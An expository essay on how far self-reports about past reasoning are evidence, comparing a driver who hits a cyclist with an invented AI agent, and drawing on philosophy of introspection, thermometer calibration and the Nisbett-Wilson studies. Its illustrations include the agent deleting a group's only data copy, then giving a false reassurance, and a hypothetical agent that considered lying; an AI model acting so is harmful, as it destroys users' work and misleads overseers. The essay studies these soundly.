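# Self-reports about past reasoning as evidence of dispositions

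## What does a report about past reasoning claim?

People are often asked what they were thinking when they acted. Police officers ask drivers, courts ask defendants, psychologists ask experimental subjects, and engineers now ask AI systems that run commands on a computer. The answer is a self-report, which is a statement by a person or system about its own mental or internal states, past or present. Often nobody else observed the thinking, so the self-report is the only direct account of it. Whether it can justify a finding about what went on in the speaker, or about how the speaker tends to behave, depends first on what it asserts. Two invented cases help clarify what such reports assert.

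A driver approaches a junction in daylight. When a cyclist rides out of a side road, she does not brake, and her car clips his rear wheel. A police officer asks her why. She answers, "I saw him and thought he was going to stop, so I kept going. I'm always careful around cyclists."

An AI agent (a language model that can take actions such as running commands) is told to free disk space in a research group's folders. It deletes the only copy of a month's measurements, a file with "old" in its name. When a member of the group asks why, the agent answers, "I took it for a leftover copy of the newer results, so I removed it. I always check before I delete anything."

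### How a language model produces an answer

Most readers have been in something like the driver's position, but the agent's needs more explaining. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers have set by training it on huge amounts of text. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds of this.

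The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces the next token. It has a maximum length and typically includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and what the model has already written. Many models also write out their working before or between their answers and actions, and this text is called the chain of thought. In the example, it might read, "There are two results files here. The older one looks like a copy." When the model works as an agent, it also writes commands, such as the deletion in the example. The surrounding software runs each command and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there.

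The software likewise adds the question "why did you delete it?" to the end of the context, which may or may not still contain the earlier chain of thought. The model then writes its answer token by token, as it writes any other text. The answer may draw on whatever produced the command, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that it does.

### Occurrence, cause and tendency

Each of the two answers runs three claims together.

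| Claim | The driver | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence: a certain thought took place | "thought he was going to stop" | "took it for a leftover copy" |
| Cause: the thought produced the act | "so I kept going" | "so I removed it" |
| Tendency: the speaker generally thinks or acts this way | "always careful around cyclists" | "always check before I delete" |

For a model, "a thought took place" could mean that the chain of thought contains words to that effect, or that the calculation behind the command somehow represented the file as a copy, whether or not any text mentioned it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses "internal states" for what would be called "mental states" in a person, so that its definition does not imply consciousness. The three claims also require only internal states in this sense.

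The first claim can be true even when the second is false. Suppose the driver did think that the cyclist would stop, but only once her car was too close for braking to help. Until then, she had been looking at her satnav, so the thought is not why she failed to brake. Or suppose the agent's chain of thought does contain the sentence about a copy, but its standing instructions told it to delete every file with "old" in the name. This file had "old" in its name, so the agent would have deleted it whether or not it thought the file was a copy.

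The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone may have a reason for doing something, and do it, but for a different reason, in a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. He concluded that explaining an act by a reason is a kind of causal explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he saw no other way to account for the fact that we have many reasons for what we did and only one of them is the reason we did it. The driver may have been late for work, with a van close behind her and a stop sign facing the cyclist. These are all reasons to keep going, but listing them doesn't show which one moved her. A rough test is to ask whether she would have braked without the thought. The test is rough because another reason might have produced the same act.

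"Why didn't you brake?" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations someone acts on, from reasons that explain an act without having motivated the agent. Tiredness could explain why the driver did not brake, even if she never considered it a reason to do anything. She could honestly give her reason without mentioning it. The same entry observes that when Othello decides to kill Desdemona, he weighs what she has supposedly done, not his own beliefs. People's explanations tend to have this form. If the driver had said only "he had a stop sign", she would apparently have been talking about the road. Her remark reports her reasoning only if she means that she had the sign in mind at the time, and an investigator would do well to ask whether she does.

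The second claim can be true while the third, the tendency claim, is false. The driver may have kept going because she thought the cyclist would stop, and still squeeze past cyclists every morning on the way to work. The agent may have deleted the file because it thought the file was a copy, and still delete files without checking anything in most jobs of this kind. Sometimes the listener supplies the tendency claim. The officer might conclude that this driver habitually gambles on other people giving way, though she never said so. That conclusion may be false. Perhaps a passenger had just told her, wrongly, that the side road had a red light, and she would otherwise have braked as she always does.

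A person can also have a real tendency without a matching thought. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an Airbus without any deaths after it had lost all thrust, said he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life and suggested that doing so would have been a distraction. It would be absurd to infer that he didn't care about his passengers.

A tendency like this, to act in a certain way in certain circumstances whether or not they arise, is called a disposition. The standard example is a fragile glass, which is disposed to break when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two ways in which behaviour can fail to match a disposition. Packing material can mask the glass's fragility, so that it survives a blow. Something without the disposition can also mimic it. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will end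 up in pieces whenever someone strikes it if a man who hates the sound is close enough to hear it and tears the dish apart. Similarly, an agent that tends to delete files carelessly will look careful while the file system refuses its commands, and a careful agent will look careless if another program wipes every folder it opens.

The entry also distinguishes dispositions with simple names, such as "fragile", from those described by a trigger and a response, such as "disposed to break when struck". "Careful" is a simple name. Judging whether the driver's third claim is true requires spelling out "careful" as a trigger and a response, for instance as a disposition to brake when a cyclist approaches from a side road. There may be several ways to spell it out, only some of which are true of her.

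### Faithful reports and confabulation

A faithful report names what produced the behaviour. The term comes from work on explaining the outputs of language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the system's true reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing explanations of a system's decisions, with no guarantee that they match how the system reached them. The paper warns that where faithfulness has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Both of the invented answers above are plausible, but that is little evidence of whether they are faithful.

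Confabulation is a sincere or fluent account of one's reasons that the speaker makes up afterwards rather than draws from what happened. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti gives an example in her essay *Confabulation*. A member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and says, falsely, that Tim is more confident and more experienced. She believes these reasons, but her preference comes from negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance that she is unaware of. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that people who confabulate are not necessarily wrong about which mental state they are in. The panel member does prefer Tim, but her explanation of the preference is ill-grounded. In the terms used here, a confabulator can be right about occurrence and wrong about cause.

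The definition says "sincere or fluent" because fluency is easy to observe, but it is unclear what sincerity would mean in a language model. Comșa and Shanahan asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The six-step description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They think by far the most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

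A confabulated account can also be true by luck. Suppose the driver remembers nothing of the moment before the collision, assumes that she must have expected the cyclist to stop, and happens to be right. Her report names the actual cause of her act, but that cause did not produce the report. The speaker asserts a causal link from the thought to the act, while the listener relies on a second link, from the thought to the later report. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two separate requirements for a model's report. It must be accurate, and it must causally depend on the state it describes. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) simply because its training included that sentence, without inspecting its own workings. The second link matters more to someone who wants to use self-reports as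 evidence where nobody can check them, since luck in one case gives no reason to trust the next.

### The answer as a present act

A report about past reasoning is made in the present, and the speaker may form a new judgement in making it. Asked whether she thought the cyclist would stop, the driver may picture the junction again, recall the stop sign, and conclude that of course he was going to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) discusses this as an objection to the theory that people find out what they believe by looking at the relevant facts. Someone asked whether she believes there will be a third world war can answer by considering the state of the world, but she may form a new belief in doing so, and her answer then doesn't show what she believed a minute earlier. The problem is greater when the question is about what she believed last week.

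A report that is wrong about the past can still be informative about the present. The driver's answer shows something of what she now regards as an acceptable reason for not braking, and perhaps what she would like the officer to believe. If the agent checked nothing, then "I always check before I delete anything" is a false reassurance that this model gave, in this context, when a user asked about a mistake. The research group would want to know about that behaviour, but it does not establish that the model lied, because a lie requires more than a false sentence. People may also have a motive for answering at all, since *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that an articulate, plausible explanation supports a speaker's sense of being a competent agent better than "I don't know" does.

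Some self-reports help to make themselves true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes the philosopher Victoria McGeer's view that describing oneself in a certain way, especially in public, creates commitments and expectations that one then tries to meet. She compares self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going, because the driver, unlike a passenger, can make it go where she says it will. The woman in the example may become careful around cyclists because she told the officer that she is, and anyone who tested her a month later would then be measuring a disposition that the interview helped to create. An agent's statement that it always checks stays in its context, for a while at least, and can influence later commands. These effects apply only to what happens after the report, so they give the speaker no special authority about past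 reasoning.

### Privileged access

The usual reason given for asking the speaker, rather than relying on an observer, is that she has privileged access, meaning she knows things about herself that an outsider with the same public evidence would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge of one's own mental states. According to the entry on self-knowledge, philosophers have two ideas in mind, that such knowledge is especially secure and that the person gets it by a method nobody else can use on her.

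*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI by asking whether a model has a kind of access that an external observer with the same behavioural data lacks. For the agent, that observer is an engineer who reads the same context. If the agent bases its answer only on the file names and commands recorded there, the engineer could answer just as well, and asking the agent only saves reading time.

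Researchers disagree about whether a model's reading of its own output should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state because of a causal process linking that state to the report. In one example, a model estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, from the style of its recent writing. They consider a correct estimate a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affects the text from which the model makes the estimate. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which adopts Lindsey's stricter criteria, requires the causal path to stay inside the model and excludes inferences from text the model has already produced. Only the stricter rule tracks privileged access, since anyone who reads the text could make the same inference.

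People, too, have more authority over some of these three claims than others. As philosophers ordinarily use the word, introspection reaches only current or very recent states. The entry on introspection describes someone who was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk. She may know that she was, but introspection today can give her at most a vivid memory of it. So once some time has passed, even the claim that a thought occurred depends on memory. Many philosophers think that we learn the bases of our own decisions in much the same way as we learn other people's, and contemporary philosophers of mind generally deny that we can directly introspect character traits. On these views, the driver is best placed to report that she had the thought, but has much less of an advantage over her passenger in reporting the basis of her decision ("so") or her disposition ("always").

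### Degrees of being unobserved

Unobserved reasoning is reasoning that no outside observer has a direct record of. The driver alone in a silent car leaves no record at all. A dashboard camera would record the cyclist and the car's speed, which are evidence about what the driver could have seen, but not her thoughts. Similarly, a log of the agent's commands shows the deletion but not the reasoning behind it.

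Other cases leave a partial record. The camera's microphone may have picked up the driver muttering "he'll stop", or the agent's operator may have kept the chain of thought, or only a summary of it. A contemporaneous record, meaning one made during the reasoning, can show whether certain words occurred before the act. It may still omit whatever produced the act, because neither muttering nor a chain of thought necessarily includes everything that was going on.

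Some records are no longer visible to the speaker. An operator may store the agent's chain of thought and remove it from the context before anyone asks about the file. The nearest human equivalent is a voice memo that the driver recorded at the wheel and has since forgotten, and that the police now hold. Once an investigator opens such a record, the reasoning is no longer strictly unobserved, though the speaker answers as if it were. In other cases, the agent still has its full working in context, while the person asking sees only the final answer. If the agent's report then agrees with the working, the agent may simply have read it from there. Anyone who compares a report with a record therefore needs to know who could see the record when the speaker gave the report.

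## Can a report that nobody can check count as evidence?

People usually trust an instrument because someone has compared its readings with something else. A cook who doubts a thermometer, for example, can put it in melting ice and see whether it reads zero. But when the driver says that she thought the cyclist would stop, there seems to be nothing to compare her statement with.

*Calibrating Introspection* (Spener 2015) quotes a 2004 passage in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. He thought it arises for every instrument and mental capacity, and he divided it into two questions. The first is when introspection works, for instance whether the person must be alert and undistracted. The second is what it is accurate about, since a person may judge her own hunger accurately but not her reasons for disliking a colleague.

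*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) explains why checking an introspective report is harder than checking a thermometer. If two people dip their toes in the same pool, and one finds it clearly warmer than 20°C and the other clearly colder, at least one of them is wrong. But nobody else can introspect the driver's mind, and an outsider cannot directly observe what she reports on in some other way. The paper is about conscious experience, mostly at the moment of the report. Reports about past reasoning can also be wrong because of memory errors, but an investigator has more to check them against, because reasoning tends to affect what people do.

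### Evidence without a public check

One traditional view holds that scientific evidence comes only from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. This would exclude reports that nobody can check. Goldman argued against this view in 1997, partly because cognitive scientists routinely rely on their subjects' introspective reports. He also rejected the weaker requirement that someone must have publicly validated the method's reliability. Memory is comparable, since any test of whether people remember correctly depends at some point on the experimenter's own memory, yet nobody concludes that memories are worthless as evidence.

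*Scientific Methods Must Be Public* contrasts Goldman and others who consider these methods private with philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, who think they are as public as any other. Dennett proposes treating the report as data about how things seem to the speaker. The investigator records what the speaker says, assumes she means it, and describes her world as she sees it, without deciding whether the description is true. An anthropologist can describe a tribe's forest god in the same way without believing in it. The investigator then looks for the best explanation of why the speaker says these things, and their being true is only one possibility.

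Dennett's method lets us record that it now seems to the driver that she expected the cyclist to stop, which hardly anyone could dispute. But the officer asked about the moment before the collision, and the method leaves that to further evidence. For the agent, even "how things seem to the speaker" may assume too much. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* compares a language model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary. However detailed the diary, the character does not exist, and readers cannot tell from it what went on in the author's mind. The safe datum about the agent is that this model produced this answer in this context.

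Goldman gives a reason not to discard the report, and Dennett gives a way to record it without overclaiming. An investigator still needs to know how strongly the report supports the claim that the thought occurred.

### Thermometers without a standard

The kitchen thermometer only moves the problem back a step, because somebody had to validate the first thermometers without a trusted one to compare them with. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang examined how they did it in the 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains the difficulty. We can't observe temperature (X) directly, so we infer it from the height of a liquid in a tube (Y). This requires a law X = f(Y), which we can't test without already knowing X. Marking the freezing and boiling points of water and dividing the space between them evenly doesn't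 solve the problem, because thermometers made this way disagree. When one filled with mercury reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and comparing each thermometer's reading with the temperature he calculated. Mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton disputed that assumption, and testing it required a thermometer.

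In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault managed with a much weaker assumption. He asked only whether thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C and mercury in crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Passing the test did not prove that air thermometers were right. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough to support further work. Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is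 imperfect and use it to develop a better one, which can then correct the original.

An interviewer could apply a version of Regnault's test to the driver by asking her again a week later. The principle of single value holds here, because either she had the thought at that moment or she didn't. If her two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the interviewer has found an error without access to her mind. He learns much less if they agree, because she may be remembering her first answer, whereas one air thermometer's reading doesn't affect another's. Asking twenty copies of the agent has a similar weakness, since they have the same training and may make the same mistake.

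Mckilliam calls one objection to this use of the history of thermometers the primacy worry. Scientists came to trust behavioural signs of experience only because those signs correlated with what people reported, so it seems odd that scientists could then use the signs to reject the reports. He answers with two inferences to the best explanation. First, people notice that how hot things feel correlates with how much fluids expand, and infer that temperature causes both. Later, touch and a thermometer give different results about whether two buckets of water are equally warm. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that the result from touch is wrong, even though people first trusted thermometers because they matched what people felt.

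Mckilliam's main example is mental imagery. Some people report that they see nothing at all when they imagine things, and for a long time it was doubtful whether anyone could test this. In one test, people look at a red grid with one eye and a green grid with the other, and see the two alternately. Imagining a green grid beforehand usually makes people more likely to see green first. Keogh and Pearson found in 2018 that this effect was almost absent in people who reported having no imagery. Another study found that such people react less to frightening stories, as measured by skin conductance, but not significantly less to frightening pictures. In a third, their pupils did not respond to the brightness of imagined objects. So if someone claims vivid imagery but shows none of these effects, there is now some reason to think her report is wrong. The findings don't all fit together neatly, since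 people who scored low on an imagery questionnaire still showed the usual pattern when rotating shapes in their heads.

This seems to be the best reply to the claim that private reports can't be calibrated, though it works most easily for a lasting capacity that researchers can test many times. The driver's thought occurred only once, so research like this could show how often people in her position report such thoughts correctly, but it would not verify her report.

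### Correction by everyday success

Spener thinks that ordinary life already corrects introspection a lot. A birdwatcher turns the ring on her binoculars until the bird stops looking fuzzy, and a natural explanation is that she knows whether things look fuzzy to her. A diner who orders a pizza to match his hunger learns how well he judged it from the leftovers or from how full he feels. These abilities support trust only in the judgements they require. Ordering the right pizza takes only a rough idea of how hungry one is, so it doesn't show whether people can detect minute differences in hunger. Spener concludes that introspection tends to succeed with "middle-of-the-road" contents, which are more informative than "pain now" but much less ambitious than theories of consciousness.

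All of Spener's examples are about the present. A bookkeeper whose column doesn't add up might show a comparable ability for past reasoning. She recalls that the phone rang while she was carrying a one, checks that step, and finds the mistake. If people can regularly do this, their memory of the steps they took deserves some trust. It is harder to find an ability that depends on the driver being right about "so I kept going". If she is wrong about the reason, she may never notice, because the error needn't affect how well she does anything afterward. An agent that explains its mistake and then repairs it has shown a useful ability, but it may have found the mistake by reading the transcript. Spener allows that people's success can also have another explanation, since a diner may order a medium pizza because it has always been enough before.

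### The case for unreliability

Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known critic of introspection in this debate, although he describes himself as a conflicted friend of it in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013). In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he holds that introspecting current conscious experience is possible and important, but that people mostly do it badly. One of his examples is dreaming. In the 1950s, researchers found that most people reported dreaming in black and white. By the 1960s, when most films were in colour and more people had colour televisions, most people reported dreaming in colour, according to the summary of his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*. Either films changed people's dreams or many people were wrong about something they had experienced night after night.

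The dream case is closer to the driver's than most cases in this literature, because people report their dreams afterwards. It suggests that a report can depend more on what people around the speaker consider normal than on what happened. It isn't conclusive, since films may really have changed dreams. *Could Introspection Be Unreliable* describes two complaints that critics make about introspective reports, that nobody can test them and that psychologists have found many of them to be false. These complaints are hard to combine, because if psychologists have shown some reports to be false, they must have had a way to test them, and the same method might show others to be true.

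Jack and Roepstorff also point to experiments on perception, memory and problem solving in which carefully collected reports proved reliable. *Introspective Insecurity* argues that Schwitzgebel's case falls short of its aims and that some kinds of experience appear to be more elusive than others. That seems right, so a single verdict on introspection would be little use to the officer. "I saw him" is a much more modest claim than a theory of visual experience, so errors about the theory are weak grounds for doubting the report.

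### Interpreting oneself and making up one's mind

Peter Carruthers gives a more specific reason for doubt in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people know their own judgements and decisions much as they know other people's, by interpreting evidence. He accepts that they have direct access to sensory events, including the words and pictures that go through their heads. But on his view, when the driver concludes that she had judged the cyclist would stop, she is interpreting those events along with her behaviour and the situation. His main evidence is experiments in which people confidently give the wrong reasons for what they did. They notice no difference between these cases and the ones in which they are right, as one would expect if they were interpreting themselves in both.

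An opponent can reply that people might sometimes interpret and sometimes know directly, without being able to tell which, and the experiments don't rule this out. Even if Carruthers is right, the driver's report isn't worthless, because she has more evidence to interpret than her passenger does. If the words "he'll stop" went through her head, only she has that evidence. Her advantage depends on how much of it she remembers, and she would have little advantage if no inner speech or imagery accompanied the act.

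Richard Moran gives people more authority because, he argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), we often know our attitudes by forming them rather than by observing them. Someone asked whether she intends to take a job can answer by considering the job and deciding. She doesn't have to search her mind for an intention, and if she decides sincerely, her answer is normally right.

This authority does not extend to past reasoning, because nothing the driver decides now can determine what she thought as she approached the junction. At most, Moran's view helps when an attitude has lasted. If she decides that she believes in leaving cyclists plenty of room, and nothing has changed her mind since the collision, she probably believed it then, though that wouldn't show that the belief affected what she did.

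### Whether testimony deserves trust by default

The officer has only the driver's word, and philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs a reason to take someone's word. David Hume thought we are right to believe people because experience has taught us that what they say usually fits the facts. Thomas Reid replied that children believe what they hear long before they have any such experience, and that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to expect it from others. In 1993, Tyler Burge argued that we are entitled to accept what we understand someone to be presenting as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker objected a year later that this would make listeners gullible, and that they must keep assessing whether the speaker is sincere and competent.

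The driver is a difficult case for Hume's approach because experience rarely shows whether a statement about a private thought is true. On Burge's view, the officer is entitled to start by believing her, but he has two reasons not to continue. She may face a fine, and people are often wrong about what caused their behaviour. The second reason counts mainly against "so I kept going" and much less against "I saw him".

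It is doubtful whether the default of believing what we are told extends to machines. Reid bases it on human nature. Burge bases it roughly on the idea that intelligible statements come from a rational source, but a language model can produce such statements because engineers trained it on the statements of rational people. Moran has defended another basis, that a speaker who tells someone something vouches for it and accepts responsibility for its being true. The research group can't hold the agent responsible in this way, although it can complain to the company that sold the agent.

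Zakharova adds what philosophers call the gaming problem. Engineers train models on human writing and then tune them to behave like a helpful human assistant, so a model can produce the verbal signs of a mental state without having the state. She concludes that nobody should take its self-reports at face value, and that it remains open whether they are evidence of a mental life at all. She seems right about face value. But a barometer is useful because its reading depends on the air pressure, and an agent's answers can be evidence about what happened earlier in the same way, whether or not the agent has a mental life. The issue is whether the answers vary with what happened earlier, and how much.

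### The likelihood ratio

A report supports a claim if the speaker would be more likely to make it were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A listener can use it to update a prior probability, meaning the probability that she gave the claim before hearing the report:

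posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose the agent told the research group about the deleted file straight away. A member of the group later asks, "Did you consider lying to us about it?" The agent answers, "Yes, I thought about saying that the disk had failed." Before asking, she thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had considered lying. The table uses invented numbers to show what she should believe after a "yes" or a "no" from three speakers.

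| Speaker | Says yes if it did consider lying | Says yes if it did not | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately informative | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| Agrees with most suggestions | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 11% | 9% |
| Rarely admits it falsely | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 62.5% | 7% |

In 1,000 cases like the one in the first row, the speaker considered lying in 100 and says so in 60 of them. In the other 900, it did not consider lying but says that it did in 270. So 60 of the 330 admissions, or 18%, are true.

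The speaker in the last row conceals the thought 70% of the time, but its admission is by far the strongest evidence in the table because it almost never admits the thought falsely. The speaker in the middle row admits the thought twice as often when it occurred, but its "yes" is nearly worthless as evidence because the question alone was usually enough to produce it. She learns little from any of the three denials.

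The prior matters as well. If she had started at 1%, the admission in the last row would have raised her estimate only to 13%. Even at 62.5%, she has reason to believe only that the agent considered lying on this occasion. The claim that it tends to lie is separate and has its own prior and likelihood ratio.

For a real speaker, somebody has to estimate the two probabilities. Suppose she knows that the speaker would say yes 30% of the time if it had considered lying, but knows only that it would say yes somewhere between 2% and 30% of the time if it hadn't. Then after a "yes", the probability that it had considered lying could be anything from 62.5% down to 10%, which is where she started. This is an easier form of the calibration problem, because she needs to know only roughly how often speakers like this one say such things when they are true and when they are false. She doesn't need a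 perfect standard or a check on this particular report.

### Unchecked reports and uncheckable ones

She can get those rates only from cases in which someone knows the truth, so it matters whether a report merely happens to be unchecked or is of a kind that nobody can ever check. No one can now establish whether the driver saw the cyclist, but researchers can put other drivers in a simulator, track their eyes, and ask them afterwards what they saw. Similarly, engineers can give the agent's model tasks in which they have planted the cause of its choice, then ask it why it made that choice. If the reports in these tests are usually right, that is a reason to give weight to a similar report when the truth is unknown.

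Checking some reports supports trusting others only to the extent that the cases are similar. A driver may behave differently in a simulator, where there is no risk of a fine, and a model that accurately answers questions about a harmless choice may not do so when asked whether it considered lying. Regnault's mercury thermometers all agreed at 100°C but differed by several degrees at 350°C, so testing them only up to 100°C would not have revealed the difference.

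A kind of report is uncheckable in the stronger sense if nobody could find out the truth in any case. Suppose the driver says her thought had an inner quality that made no difference to her behaviour, her brain or anything else. No experiment could estimate how often people say this falsely, so the listener could only assume a likelihood ratio. The same is true of a claim that a language model felt reluctant, if the person making it would accept nothing in the model's calculations, text or behaviour as evidence against it. Claims about reasoning don't have to be uncheckable in this way. Saying that a thought led to an act implies that the act would often have been different without the thought, which is at least the sort of thing an experiment can address.

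Some reports that seem impossible to check turn out to be checkable, as happened with mental imagery. Gualtiero Piccinini, whom a commenter quotes in *The Unreliability of Introspection*, suggests identifying the mechanisms that produce introspective reports and how they malfunction. If researchers knew when a mechanism produces true reports and when it produces invented ones, they could estimate error rates even with few past cases to count. Until then, an investigator who wants to rely on an unchecked report should be able to say which checked cases it resembles. If she can't, she has no good estimate of the likelihood ratio, and the report shouldn't change her prior belief much.

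## How accurately do people report the reasons for their earlier choices?

Psychologists can measure how often people are right about their own reasons by changing one detail of a situation for a random half of their participants. If the two halves then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the detail affected what people did. The psychologists can then ask participants why they acted as they did and count how many name that detail.

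### The stocking study

In the most famous study in this area, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured the pairs on the right, and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Later accounts give the shares, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%.

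When the interviewer asked for reasons, people cited things like the knit or the weave, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, these students were more likely to say "Tide" than students who hadn't seen the pair. Across eight prompts of this kind, the memorised words doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

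People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched it without the noise. Because people make this kind of mistake, an investigator can't safely assume that the causes they name had any effect. Wilson and Nisbett published four experiments with this design in 1978 and described people's reports as highly inaccurate, both in overlooking real causes and in naming false ones.

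Their explanation is that people judge what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one she strongly disliked had come. On this view, people will often be right about their reasons because their theories about what motivates people are often right. A driver who says she stopped because the light was changing hardly needs to introspect to be right.

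### The outside-observer test

If people explain their choices by judging what is plausible, then someone who has only heard the situation described should be able to explain those choices equally well. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that when participants' reports match observers' reports, there is no need to assume that the participants draw on private knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson turned this argument into the outside-observer test, under which psychologists should credit someone with awareness of a cause only if her report is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

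They did not apply it to the stockings, although people often retell the study as if they had. Their fullest comparison comes from an unpublished experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre, and the experimenters varied five facts about the applicant:

- whether she was physically attractive
- whether she had an excellent academic record
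- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader was about to meet her

The participants rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers never saw the application. They only answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

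The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were nearly perfect at reporting what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence and spilled coffee doesn't. But the observers' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the real effects. For the other three ratings, participants' reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, but still resembled the observers' guesses.

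The intelligence result shows that a type of report can be right almost every time and still add nothing to what the listener could have worked out alone, so high accuracy alone doesn't make a report informative. If a speaker would name the plausible cause whether or not it was the real one, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the report gives the listener little reason to change her mind.

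The test can detect private knowledge only where observers tend to guess wrong. When the real cause is the obvious one, a participant with perfect access to her own mind would score no better than an observer, because both would be right.

### What the critics objected to

Smith and Miller objected in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position as stated, since an accurate report counted as a lucky application of a theory and an inaccurate one as proof that people had no access to their mental processes. They also objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found what they considered clear evidence that participants did have such access.

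The same data could support both conclusions because each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts. If we treat those five as a sample of all the facts that might have influenced a rating, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The results for sympathy, flexibility and liking therefore don't show that participants had no access. The agreement between participants and observers is somewhat more convincing, since it is high for all four ratings, but it comes from the same five facts.

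Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for participants to detect. In these experiments, the effect of a cause is a difference between two groups, and each participant has seen only one version of the situation. A woman who read about the spilled coffee can't compare her rating with the one she would have given without reading about it. The experimenters can't make that comparison for her either, since they know only the average effect. In the detergent experiment, about half of the students who gave the target word after memorising the pair would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the correct explanation for them.

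Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right that something else influenced them more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

The stocking study has a further difficulty. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have carried over the habit of shopping around before settling. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argue that position was then at most an indirect cause. A shopper might compare each pair with the best so far and lean towards the latest one. The order in which she looked would make the last pair seem a little finer, and she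 would choose it because of that impression. She would be mistaken about the stockings, but she could still report accurately what she had thought of them and sincerely deny that she had preferred a pair because it was on the right.

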